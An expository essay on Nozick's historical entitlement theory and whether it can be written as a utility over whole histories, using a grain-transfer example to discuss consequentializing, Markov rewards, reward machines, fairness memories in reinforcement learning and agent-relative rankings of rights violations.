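# Writing historical entitlement as a utility over whole histories

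## Entitlement, end states and the idea of ranking whole histories

Theories of distributive justice are accounts of who should hold what. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether a holding is just depends on its history. He rejected the approach of many other theories, which base justice on the holdings themselves, such as whether they are equal or produce as much welfare as possible.

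Other philosophers, mostly since the 1980s, have defended the claim that one can rewrite any plausible moral theory as a ranking of outcomes and an instruction to bring about a top-ranked outcome. This claim seems to conflict with Nozick's view. His theory is an obvious test, because it concerns what people did, while a ranking of outcomes seems to concern only what will result. Whether such a ranking can capture his theory depends on what counts as an outcome. On the broadest proposal, an outcome is a whole history of the world, including everything that anyone did to anyone else.

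### How a holding comes to be just

Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, the chapter that sets out the theory, divides the subject into acquisition (how an unheld thing may come to be someone's), transfer (how it may pass from one person to another, by gift or exchange but not by fraud) and rectification (what people owe once somebody has broken the rules on the other two). He leaves the detailed content of all three open. What he does give is a definition of entitlement for a world in which nobody has ever broken the rules:

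1. Whoever acquires an unheld thing in the way that justice in acquisition allows is entitled to it.
2. Whoever receives a thing from a person entitled to it, in the way that justice in transfer allows, becomes entitled to it in turn.
3. Nobody is entitled to anything except through repeated use of clauses 1 and 2.

The definition is inductive, like the usual definition of the natural numbers as zero and everything reachable from zero by adding one. Clause 1 gives the starting points, clause 2 gives the step, and clause 3 excludes everything else, so need or merit alone entitles nobody to a holding. To find out whether someone is entitled to a sack of grain, one traces it back through its holders to the person who first acquired it. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold under it. Because the actual world contains theft, fraud and enslavement, the full theory also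 counts a holding as just when it corrects an earlier wrong, though Nozick leaves open questions such as how far back one must go.

Nozick calls principles of this kind historical and contrasts them with end-state principles. For an end-state principle, a table of who has what contains all the relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the contrast with three ways of distributing income among three people. The last column below shows what an end-state principle leaves out.

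| Distribution | A | B | C | Total | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | A is partly free, but B and C exploit A like a slave for one week a month |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | A is B's slave and C is the overseer |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | A is wholly free |

Going by the numbers, someone who wants the largest total picks D2. An egalitarian and a follower of the philosopher John Rawls both pick D1, since Rawls's difference principle favours the distribution with the largest minimum share. All of these choices look bad once one has read the last column.

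The example is strong evidence against end-state principles but weaker evidence for entitlement in particular, because other principles, such as distribution according to moral merit, also use information about the past. Nozick calls the merit principle "patterned" because it requires shares to vary with some feature of the recipients, and he argues separately against patterns. He imagines that holdings start in any pattern you like and that a million people each pay twenty-five cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends the season with $250,000 and the holdings no longer fit the pattern, yet it is hard to see who has a complaint. If Nozick is right, just holdings need not fit any pattern. This makes it hard to turn entitlement into a target, because describing the holdings is not enough to specify the target.

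### Ana, Ben and ten units of grain

A small example makes the difficulty exact. Ana justly holds 6 units of grain, Ben justly holds 4, and a machine can move units between their stores. Suppose the day can go in one of three ways:

- *Stay*: nobody moves anything. Ana ends with 6 and Ben with 4.
- *Gift*: Ana has the machine move 2 of her units to Ben. She ends with 4 and he ends with 6.
- *Theft*: Ben has the machine move 2 of Ana's units to him without her leave. She ends with 4 and he ends with 6.

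*Gift* is just and *Theft* is not, but both end with holdings of (4, 6), so any function u that scores only final holdings gives them the same score. The usual end-state principles distinguish even less, because they ignore names and treat two distributions with the same profile as equally just. Since (6, 4) has the same profile as (4, 6), all three histories tie. One could attach names and favour distributions in which Ana has 6, but that would mark down her gift as well as his theft.

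Adding the earlier holdings does not distinguish *Gift* from *Theft* either, because both go from (6, 4) to (4, 6). Nozick makes the general point that a structural principle applied to a sequence of distributions has the same faults as one applied to a single moment.

Another possible repair is to ask whether just steps could lead from the old holdings to the new ones. Nozick rules this out by comparing justice with logic. Just transfers preserve justice much as valid rules of inference preserve truth. But a conclusion that *could* be deduced from true premises is true even if nobody ever deduces it, whereas a holding that could have arisen by just steps may still be unjust. A thief has no title to what he took, even if his victims could have given it to him. In *Theft*, Ben has no title to the 2 units because Ana did not give them to him, though she could have.

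### Widening the outcome

The version of consequentialism at issue here is a theory about acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* defines it as the view that an act is right ultimately because no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. The best-known example, classical utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by their total pleasure minus pain. A theory's judgment that an act is permitted, required or forbidden is called its deontic verdict on the act. Portmore's *Consequentialism* shows why the word "ultimately" matters with the case of a believer who thinks that God forbids exactly those acts that fail to maximize the good. The believer reaches the same verdict as the traditional consequentialist on every act, but is not a consequentialist, because the believer thinks God's command is what makes an act wrong.

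The definition does not fix how to rank outcomes or how much an outcome includes. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, distinguishes an act's narrow outcome, meaning its downstream effects, from its broad outcome, which includes the act itself. Utilitarians had little use for the broad notion, because whether an act keeps a promise or compensates the victim of an old injustice does not in itself change how much pleasure follows from it. But a consequentialist can value things other than pleasure, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard practice now is to define an act's outcome as everything that would be the case if someone performed it.

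The narrow outcome of Ben's taking the grain is that he has 6 units, Ana has 4, and whatever follows from that. The broad outcome also includes the fact that he took 2 units from someone who was entitled to them and had not agreed. A ranking of histories can therefore depend on whether entitlements were respected.

A utility function over histories represents such a ranking by giving higher-ranked histories higher numbers. Let *Stay* and *Gift* have utility 1 and *Theft* utility 0. An act is permissible if no available act outranks it. Ben can leave the grain alone or take it, and leaving it leads to the higher-ranked history, so he may not take it. Ana can keep her grain or give 2 units away, and these tie, so she may do either. Both results match the entitlement theory. So far only the order of the numbers matters, so 7, 7 and −3 would work equally well.

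Muñoz correctly points out that the past is the same whatever an agent does, so facts about the past cannot make the outcome of one option worse than the outcome of another. Ana's just title to her 6 units, for example, belongs both to the history in which Ben robs her and to the history in which he doesn't. This is compatible with ranking whole histories, because the past still helps to determine what sort of act each option is. A history can be written as (h, a, f), where h is everything up to the choice, a is the act and f is what follows. When Ben chooses, h is common to all his options, but the relation between h and a varies. Suppose that last week Ana had stolen those very 2 units from Ben. Then the same movement of the machine might amount to recovering his property, depending on what the principle of rectification permits. A utility defined on (h, a, f) can reflect that difference,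 while one defined on f alone cannot.

So it seems that even a maximizing theory can respect the past. It is fair to ask whether assigning the numbers does more than restate verdicts already reached by other means, and some critics, including Nozick, have thought this sort of move a gimmick.

### How the idea grew

In 1982 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed that the ranking of outcomes should reflect, among other things, whether people violate rights in them. Suppose Abe can keep Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise, but only by breaking one of his own. If broken promises make an outcome worse, two are presumably worse than one, so Sen's proposal on its own implies that Abe ought to break his. This conflicts with common sense and with side constraints, Nozick's term for limits on action that hold even when crossing one would prevent more violations than it involves.

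Sen answered, also in 1982, by letting the ranking depend on who is doing the ranking. Regan, in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, a critical reply to which Sen responded in 1983, describes each agent as having the task of maximizing some function over states of affairs. The morality is evaluator-neutral if every agent has the same function. If the functions may differ, Abe can rank one broken promise of his own below two broken promises by other people, and a bystander can rank them the other way round. The usual justification is that Abe bears a responsibility for his own promises that he does not bear for other people's.

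Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, argued that common-sense morality differs from utilitarianism in being agent-centred. Both can be consequentialist, and on his account philosophers had confused the two contrasts. Louise (2004), in *Relativity of Value and the Consequentialist Umbrella*, argued similarly that once every theory counts as consequentialist, the remaining dispute is whether value is agent-neutral or agent-relative. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) gave the usual statement of the procedure for recasting a theory as consequentialist. The procedure takes whatever considerations the original theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and makes them relevant to how the act's outcome ranks. For entitlement, one such consideration might be that someone takes a thing from its rightful holder without consent, which then lowers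 the rank of any history in which it happens. Portmore argued that the procedure works for every plausible theory.

Dreier's *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011) went further. He claimed that each plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts and, much more contentiously, that nothing about a moral view matters except its verdicts.

### Why anyone would want the translation

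These philosophers had different aims. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder separated three arguments that earlier writers had conflated. Their proponents are now called earnest, notational and pragmatic consequentializers.

Earnest consequentializers, Portmore among them, want a better moral theory. They are drawn to the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, but they think utilitarianism gets particular cases badly wrong, so they look for a ranking of outcomes that preserves the idea without those verdicts. They don't need a perfect match with the original theory. They adjust their judgments about acts and about which outcomes an agent ought to prefer until the two cohere, which may mean giving up a verdict. Suppose the entitlement theory forbids taking 2 of Ana's units to keep a stranger alive, but nobody can seriously believe that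 one ought to prefer the history in which the stranger dies. An earnest consequentializer may then drop the prohibition and count the resulting theory as an improvement on Nozick's.

Dreier, a notational consequentializer, claims that a theory and its counterpart are one view in two notations, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. A single possible history on which their verdicts diverged would refute this claim for that pair. He must also show that theories with the same verdicts in every possible world do not differ in substance, which a believer in divine commands would deny. His reason is that our idea of a good outcome is not robust enough to be separated from our idea of what we are to choose. If one person calls equality good and another says only that it helps to make acts right, he thinks they will soon notice that they have nothing to disagree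 about. Schroeder is unpersuaded, since many moral theorists treat an outcome's goodness as only one of several reasons for choosing it, and Dreier himself describes his view as a hunch.

The pragmatic motive is more modest. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, uses utilities and probabilities, and a list of rights and duties supplies neither. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply it when information is imperfect. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele do something similar, and grant that their models misrepresent or obscure the reasons that a believer in duties would give. Pragmatic success therefore requires the right verdicts and a function one can calculate with, but it need not preserve the explanation. Schroeder worries about side effects. Economists who compare health programmes by cost-effectiveness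 could include fair distribution in their calculations, and many think it matters, but the simplest version of the method omits it and in practice they rarely go beyond that version.

Schroeder also noticed that the earnest and notational projects are incompatible. A consequentialized theory can be more plausible than the original only if the two are different theories, and Dreier holds that they are the same. The pragmatic argument is compatible with either project, and Dreier relies on it. He accepts that one can rewrite consequentialist theories in terms of duties as easily as the reverse, so he defends his preference for the ranking on the ground that a common format makes the important differences between moral theories easier to see.

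## What the record of a history must contain

A ranking of whole histories can respect entitlements, but no one could write down everything that happens or feed it all into a machine, so whoever builds the utility function has to choose which facts it may depend on. Two histories that agree on all of those facts get the same number, even if only one contains a robbery, and adjusting the numbers later can't separate them.

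### Why a series of distributions is not enough

An obvious way to record a history is a table of who holds what at every moment. This table contains more information than a list of final holdings. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. On the first schedule, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. On the second, both countries get 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 either way, but the second schedule may seem fairer, especially if early doses prevent more illness. Justifying that preference requires comparing the monthly totals, because the final totals are the same.

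Nozick counted principles that work on a series of distributions as end-state principles too. An egalitarian might, for instance, give someone more this year to make up for having had less last year, but in Nozick's view the egalitarian is still judging by the structure of the holdings. What people did to one another helped produce the earlier distributions, but nobody can work out what they did from the distributions alone.

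Let d(H) be the series of holdings in a history H. A utility that depends only on the series has the form u(H) = v(d(H)) for some function v, so u(H₁) = u(H₂) whenever d(H₁) = d(H₂). *Gift* and *Theft* have the same series, and taking readings more often cannot distinguish them. If the machine carries one unit at a time and somebody takes a reading after each trip, both histories have the series (6, 4), (5, 5), (4, 6).

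### Acts, consent, fraud and origin

The missing facts are about how the grain moved. Adding three histories to *Gift* and *Theft* helps show which of these facts matter. In *Errand*, Ana wants Ben to have 2 units and asks him to work the machine himself. In *Swindle*, Ana sends Ben 2 units because he told her that his daughter is starving, but he has no daughter. In *Tainted gift*, Ana freely sends Ben 2 units that she stole from a third person last month, so this history drops the assumption that she justly holds all 6 of her units. All five histories have the same series of holdings.

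| History | Who works the machine | Does Ana agree? | Does Ben deceive her? | Was Ana entitled to the 2 units? | Is Ben entitled to them afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gift* | Ana | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *Errand* | Ben | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *Theft* | Ben | no | no | yes | no |
| *Swindle* | Ana | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *Tainted gift* | Ana | yes | no | no | no |

*Gift* and *Errand* differ only in who works the machine, and the verdict is the same. *Errand* and *Theft* differ only in whether Ana agreed, and the verdict changes. A log of commands is therefore a poor substitute for a record of consent, because it separates *Gift* from *Theft* but groups *Errand* with *Theft*. *Swindle* differs from *Gift* only in the lie, and *Tainted gift* differs from *Gift* only in where the grain came from. The verdict changes in both of these pairs too, so a utility that matches the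 entitlement theory has to depend on consent, fraud and origin.

Origin requires the most detailed record of the three, because the record has to follow particular units. If Ana's 2 stolen units are mixed with 4 that are rightfully hers, "Ana sends Ben 2 units" doesn't specify which ones she sent. Either the record must track each unit separately or the theory must supply a rule for mixtures.

However, nobody needs to enter titles by hand at every step. Nozick's definition of entitlement works forward from first acquisitions, so one can compute titles from events. A register could have two columns for each unit of grain, one for who has it and one for who is entitled to it. A valid gift changes both columns. A theft changes only the first, and returning the grain changes it back. At the end of *Theft*, the register shows that Ben has 2 units to which Ana is entitled, whereas a table of holdings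 would record only that Ben has them.

Although the register is compact, the information for it is hard to collect. Scales and cameras can show that grain moved, but finding out whether Ana agreed, and whether she agreed because of a lie, requires knowing what was said and what each person believed. If someone records a swindle as a gift, even a utility function with the right form can give the wrong answer.

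### What would have happened otherwise

Rectification requires counterfactual information, which no list of actual events contains. In Nozick's sketch, the principle uses past injustices, what actually followed from them, and the best available estimate of what would have happened if the injustice had not occurred, or the expected value where there are only probabilities. It yields one or more acceptable descriptions of holdings. If the actual holdings match none of these, people must change them to match one.

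Suppose Ben takes 2 units of grain from Ana in spring, and she would have sown them. Each unit sown yields 4 units in a good summer and nothing in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. In spring, the expected harvest from the missing grain is therefore 2 × 4 × ½ = 4 units. By autumn, everyone knows the summer was good. Since the theft didn't affect the weather, the best estimate of what Ana would have had is now 8 units. If she would have stored the grain instead, the estimate is 2.

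These answers differ even though the list of acts and holdings is the same in every case, so a utility u(H) defined on that list can't be right in all of them. The utility needs a second argument, a causal model M of what depends on what, which makes it u(H, M). To apply the model, one uses the actual record to settle whatever the theft did not influence, removes the theft, and works out what follows. The record must therefore include the weather, which is neither an act nor a holding.

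If a complete history includes Ana's plans, the soil and the weather, then these facts and the laws of nature may settle what would have happened. A utility over complete histories would then need no causal model as a separate input. But whoever evaluates it would still have to use the laws to work out what would have happened, which in practice requires a causal model. One could also count facts about what would have happened as part of the outcome, since an outcome includes everything that would be the case. This is philosophically legitimate, but it gives an engineer no way to find out those facts.

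Estimates get worse the longer ago the injustice happened. After one season they only have to cover a harvest, but after a century they have to cover several generations of saving, marriage and migration. Some of the victim's descendants would probably not have been born without the injustice, so it isn't clear what it would mean to compare their holdings with those they would have had in the other history.

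The relevant past includes events from before someone switched the machine on. If the machine starts work on Monday with Ana holding 6 units of grain and Ben 4, its log shows no earlier injustice, even though Ben's grandfather may have stolen the land on which Ben's grain grew. The grain example stipulates that Ana and Ben justly hold what they have, but in a real store somebody has to supply that information or guess.

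In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick suggests that a rough rule for repairing past injustices might be to arrange society so that the worst-off group does as well as possible. The rule assumes that victims of injustice generally do worse than they otherwise would, and that people in the worst-off group are the most likely to be victims of the most serious injustices, or descendants of those victims. It is very close to Rawls's difference principle, but here it substitutes for missing records. Nozick grants that this particular rule may be implausible and thinks each society must look for one that suits its own history. He also concedes that his theory cannot be used to condemn a scheme of transfer payments unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify it. By the same reasoning, a builder who has no information about the past is not entitled to start the machine with a record that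 contains no wrongs.

### Rewards that depend only on the present

The usual design for a learning machine makes even the recent past hard to take into account. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward in total. The standard mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and a new state s′ follows. The process has the Markov property if the probabilities of the new state depend only on s and a:

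P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a, and everything before).

A reward is Markov if it too depends only on the present step, meaning s alone, s and a, or s, a and s′. The agent then maximizes the expected value of a sum such as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, investigated which tasks a designer can convey through such a reward. They distinguished three kinds of task:

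- a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The reward must make all of the acceptable policies tie for best and leave every other policy strictly worse;
- a partial ordering of policies, which allows more grades than "acceptable" and "unacceptable";
- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

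The last kind of task is the closest to a ranking of histories, although a trajectory covers only the part of the world's history that falls within the agent's problem. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind includes a task, in some environment, that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. No reward based on position alone makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

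Abel and colleagues' proof in the appendix uses a smaller example, with two steps and two actions, in which the agent should take each action exactly once. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions at the first step, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards at the second. The good trajectories earn x₁ + γy₂ and x₂ + γy₁, and the bad ones earn x₁ + γy₁ and x₂ + γy₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the two good trajectories cannot both earn more than the two bad ones.

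Entitlement leads to the same difficulty. Suppose that on the first day 2 units of grain go from Ana to Ben, either as a gift or by theft, and that on the second day the machine either leaves them with him or moves them back without asking him. It should move them back after a theft but leave them after a gift, since moving a gift back would be a taking from Ben. But on the second morning the holdings are (4, 6) in both cases. If the state consists of the holdings, the first requirement implies that moving the grain back in state (4, 6) earns more than leaving it, and the second implies that it earns less, so no Markov reward on holdings satisfies both.

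Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all of the settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. But a reward that works in one environment may fail in another, and some tasks have a suitable reward in every environment but no single reward that works in all of them. That is a drawback for a principle of justice, which should apply wherever the grain is.

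Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards aside because Markov rewards are standard and the number of possible histories grows very fast with their length. If three things can happen each day, a month of 30 days has about 200 trillion possible histories, too many for an agent to learn about each one by experience. They also pointed out that a history-based reward raises the question of whether the description of the state should change as well.

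### From a utility over histories to a stream of rewards

If memory costs nothing, any utility over histories gives rise to a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the reward for an event t that follows a history h as the change in utility that it produces:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h with t added at the end. Over a whole history these changes add up to the final utility minus the initial one, so an agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum maximizes the utility. With the earlier numbers, 1 for *Stay* and *Gift* and 0 for *Theft*, and with the day starting at 1, Ben's theft earns −1 and Ana's gift earns 0. Bowling and colleagues note the price: in general the calculation needs complete memory of the history, which a bounded agent or observer may not have.

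They then asked when a reward that depends only on the latest event will do. Besides the standard axioms of rational preference, they found that preferences must satisfy a condition that they call temporal γ-indifference. It amounts to requiring that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history h with the event t added at the beginning and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary with the event. Now take two continuations, k (Ben keeps the grain) and b (it goes back to Ana). The equation implies that

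u(t·k) − u(t·b) = γ(t)[u(k) − u(b)].

A different first event can therefore widen, narrow or close the gap between k and b, but it can't reverse it. Entitlement requires a reversal, because k is better after a gift and b is better after a theft. The same problem arises for any choice of discount whenever the value of what someone does now depends on whether an earlier transfer was just.

### One bit of memory

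The remedy is to put the relevant part of the past into the present state by adding a bit m to the holdings. When m = 1, whoever has the 2 units is not entitled to them. The bit starts at 0. It becomes 1 when the units move without the entitled person's consent, and goes back to 0 when that person recovers them or agrees to let them go. Otherwise it stays the same. The reward is −1 for each day that ends with m = 1 and 0 for every other day.

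| First day | Second day | m after day 1 | m after day 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gift | Ben keeps the grain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gift | the machine moves it back without asking Ben | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| theft | the machine moves it back to Ana | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| theft | Ben keeps the grain | 1 | 1 | −2 |

It is now better to leave the grain with Ben after a gift and to move it back after a theft. The reward is Markov again because it depends only on the enlarged state. The second morning is (4, 6) with m = 0 in one history and (4, 6) with m = 1 in the other, so the two conflicting requirements no longer apply to the same state.

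Computer scientists use a general version of the theft bit called a reward machine. It has a finite number of internal states (the theft bit has two), events in the environment move it from one to another, and each move produces a reward. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a miner finds equipment, then gold or platinum, and then walks to a market, where the reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The miner is standing in the same place in both cases, so only the machine's internal state can account for the difference. As *RM-VLM* (2026) describes, a reward that is not Markov over the states of the environment becomes Markov over pairs of an environment state and a reward-machine state.

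This solution works only if the right inputs arrive at the right time. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a decision-maker may need memory: it cannot observe everything about the present, or its objective depends on the past. Both apply to the grain store. The objective depends on whether Ana agreed, and her agreement may be observable only when she gives it. If the machine doesn't log it then, inspecting the store tomorrow won't reveal it. The log must also be safe from tampering.

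### How large the memory has to be

One bit is enough because the two units always move together. If ten units can move separately between Ana and Ben, the title column of the register can be filled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. That number is far smaller than the number of possible histories, and it does not grow with time.

Alamdari and colleagues worked out in general when a finite memory suffices. They start with a status function, which takes everything that has happened so far and returns a number for each person affected. A memory consists of a finite set of memory states, an initial state, and a rule for updating the memory after each step. They proved that some such memory makes the status function Markov exactly when the function has finitely many possible values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognize the histories that lead to it. (A finite automaton is a device that reads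 a sequence one item at a time and has a fixed number of internal states.)

The title register satisfies this condition as long as there are finitely many people and units of grain, but a record of debts may not. Suppose new grain arrives every year and Ben eats whatever he takes. Whether he still owes Ana anything depends on whether he has taken more than he has given back, and the difference can grow without limit. A finite memory cannot track every possible difference, although one large enough for any plausible debt would do in practice.

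In the definition that Alamdari and colleagues give, the initial memory state is fixed in advance, and updates use only what happens afterwards. Injustices from before the machine's first day can therefore enter the memory only through that initial state. If the builder sets the theft bit to 0 although Ben's family stole the grain, accurate logging will not correct the error unless new evidence about the past can also change the memory.

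Alamdari and colleagues designed an algorithm called FairQCM to speed up learning. After each real step, it generates extra training examples by replacing the memory's contents with other values and calculating the reward that would have followed. It can do this because the memory doesn't affect how the environment behaves. These counterfactuals are much easier to work out than the ones in rectification, which require an estimate of what Ana would have harvested.

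FairQCM was tested in two simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8. The server earns more reward the more evenly it has distributed the doughnuts so far, and none on a step that wastes one. In the second, a bank makes loans over 40 steps to four people in two groups, whose initial chances of repaying are 0.5 and 0.9. The bank has to reach a 10 per cent profit margin while giving the two groups similar numbers of loans. FairQCM got the highest fairness scores in both simulations, and every method reached the profit target in the lending one. In the doughnut shop, one of the rival agents had the same memory as FairQCM, so FairQCM's advantage there came from the additional training examples, not from a better record.

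These results are good evidence that a learner can use a summary of the past. They are weaker evidence about entitlement, because the memories in the experiments hold counts of doughnuts and loans. These counts summarize a series of distributions, and on Nozick's classification a rule that evens them out is an end-state principle. A title register would fit into the general framework, since a status function may depend on actions as well as states. The nearest thing to consent in the experiments is a penalty for lending to someone who hasn't applied, but the bank needs no memory for that because applications are part of the current state.

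### Can a fading memory hold a title?

Running totals become a problem when a system works for a long time. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, point out that a memory of everything each person has ever received keeps growing, and that the number of states an agent must learn about grows with it. They propose to let the past fade. If uₜ is what someone receives at step t, the memory for that person is

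Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where γₚ lies between 0 and 1. With γₚ = 1 nothing fades, and with γₚ = 0 only the current step counts. For anything below 1, the memory never exceeds the largest possible single benefit divided by 1 − γₚ. If a single benefit is at most 1 and γₚ = 0.99, the limit is 100, whereas a full total could reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh describe the speed of fading by its half-life, the number of steps after which an old benefit counts for half as much. The half-life is about 7 steps for γₚ = 0.9 and about 69 for γₚ = 0.99.

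In Kumar and Yeoh's experiment, an allocator gives two resources at each step to two of ten agents. Two of the ten always have high needs, so an allocator that maximised only immediate benefit would keep favouring them. The reward weighted improvements in fairness at 0.9 and total benefit at 0.1. They trained each version ten times, for a million steps each time, with episodes of between 100 and 10,000 steps. The allocator with a complete memory did well up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 it was no fairer than one with no memory. Allocators with fading memories kept learning at every length, and γₚ = 0.99 worked well for both of the fairness measures they tried. A million steps amounts to only 100 of the longest episodes, but the allocators with fading memories succeeded with the same amount of training, so a shortage of episodes can't fully explain why the complete memory failed.

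Fading gives the wrong result for titles. Suppose the memory records how much Ben has taken without consent, each step is a day, and γₚ = 0.99. Ben takes 2 units. After 69 days the entry has fallen to about 1, the same as if he had taken a single unit that day, although he still has 2 units that belong to Ana. The entry never reaches zero, so with unlimited precision one could still detect that something had happened. But the method is attractive because its memory has a fixed size, and that requires rounding. If the memory is accurate to a hundredth of a unit, one can no longer tell the theft from no theft after about 530 days.

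A gradual decline is an odd model even for titles that do expire, though one might see support for it in research, cited by Kumar and Yeoh, suggesting that people forgive old wrongs more readily than recent ones. The law often sets a limitation period, under which a claim keeps its full force until the deadline and then ends. A builder can represent this with the theft bit and a counter that runs up to the deadline, both of which are finite.

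A title that never expires is simpler still. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that any long-term memory for fairness must fade to stay bounded, but the control theory theorem they cite covers memories that combine the old entry with the new one by a fixed linear rule. The theft bit follows a different rule. If someone steals the same 2 units again, the bit stays at 1 instead of rising to 2, and if nobody touches the grain for a century, it is still 1. So a title register can be both permanent and bounded.

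Growth is a real problem for compensation claims. Ana's claim to her 2 units stays the same size, but her claim for the harvests she has lost may increase every year, and it depends on a causal estimate that becomes less reliable over time. If memory is limited, a builder could cap such claims, record them more coarsely or let them fade, but each choice would change what the machine treats as owed to her.

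## Building a ranking that gives the same verdicts

Once the record shows every taking, who did it and whether the owner agreed, someone still has to turn that record into a number. Dreier described the basic method in 1993, in a passage that Brown quotes in *Consequentialize This* (2011). One takes whatever a theory counts against an act and counts it against the act's outcome, as in Portmore's later version.

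Dreier added that the recipe does not yet fix the weights. If a theory forbids promise-breaking absolutely, its counterpart ranking has to give broken promises lexical priority, which means comparing two outcomes by their broken promises first and looking at everything else only if they tie. A theory that allows exceptions needs a finite weight. The builder also has to decide whose violations to count, and for entitlement that choice matters at least as much as the size of the weight.

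### Reading off the ranking or arguing for it

Suppose five raiders are about to take one unit of grain each from five villagers. The machine can do nothing, ring an alarm that will scare off one raider, or seize one of Ana's units against her will and give it to the raiders, which would satisfy all five. The entitlement theory permits the first two options and forbids the seizure.

The quickest way to get a ranking from these verdicts is what Portmore calls the Footian procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. Doing nothing and ringing the alarm might both get 1, and the seizure 0. If the theory adds that the machine has more moral reason to ring the alarm than to do nothing, the alarm's score rises to 2. The procedure doesn't require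 judging whether five thefts are worse than one. The ranking is guaranteed to match the original theory as long as the theory's comparisons between acts have the structure of a ranking, a condition about which Brown proved a theorem. But the procedure can't score a case until the theory's verdict on it is known.

Portmore's alternative is the coherentist procedure, in which earnest consequentializers adjust their verdicts and preferences to fit each other. The procedure treats claims about the ranking as capable of being false, because ranking one outcome above another means claiming that the agent ought to prefer it. Throughout, they hold fixed the principle that one act is morally better than another exactly when its outcome ranks higher.

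This is only worth doing if people have views about what to prefer that don't simply repeat their views about what to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, my child has fallen into the sea, and Sergio can rescue either the group that includes her or a somewhat larger group. I may think that Sergio ought to rescue the larger group and also that I ought to prefer that he rescues my child's. In another of its examples, a theory holds that it would be morally better for me to turn my daughter in to the police, but it seems that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. The Footian procedure would simply rank turning her in higher. The coherentist procedure would require giving up either the verdict or the preference.

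To apply the coherentist procedure to the raid, we must decide whether the machine, or whoever is responsible for it, ought to prefer five thefts by raiders to one seizure by the machine. If not, the entitlement theory's verdict is in doubt.

### Three ways of counting

A utility over histories needs a general formula, and the obvious one subtracts 1 for every violation, whoever commits it. In the raid, seizing Ana's unit scores −1, the alarm scores −4 and doing nothing scores −5, so under this formula the machine ought to seize the unit. Nozick called a view of this kind a "utilitarianism of rights", because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but aims to minimize violations instead of maximizing total happiness. He objected that rights are side constraints, so the machine may not seize Ana's unit even to stop the five thefts.

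Counting only the machine's own violations solves this problem. The seizure still scores −1, but doing nothing now scores 0, because the raiders commit the thefts.

This formula has trouble with a different case. *Relativized Rankings* (Hammerton 2020) describes a version of Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who correctly judges that he will kill several people in the next few days unless he kills one person now, perhaps because he would then go straight to prison. Similarly, suppose a faulty update will make the grain machine seize three units tomorrow unless it seizes one of Ana's units today, which would trigger an inspection that finds the fault. If all of the machine's own violations count equally, seizing Ana's unit scores −1 and refraining scores −3, so under this formula the machine ought to seize it.

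To avoid this result, one can make the ranking time-relative and count only violations the machine commits at the time of the choice. Refraining then scores 0 today, whatever happens tomorrow.

| What counts | Seize one unit to stop five thefts by raiders? | Seize one unit today to avoid seizing three tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|
| every violation by anyone | −1 against −5: seize | −1 against −3: seize |
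| the machine's own violations | −1 against 0: refrain | −1 against −3: seize |
| the machine's own violations today | −1 against 0: refrain | −1 against 0: refrain |

Philosophers disagree about the right verdict on Raskolnikov. Hammerton reports that in 2011 Portmore was among those who thought he should kill the one, since he will break the rule whatever he does and can at least break it less often. Louise and Frances Kamm are among those who think he must not. They ask why preventing murders by one's future self should justify killing an innocent person if preventing murders by someone else cannot.

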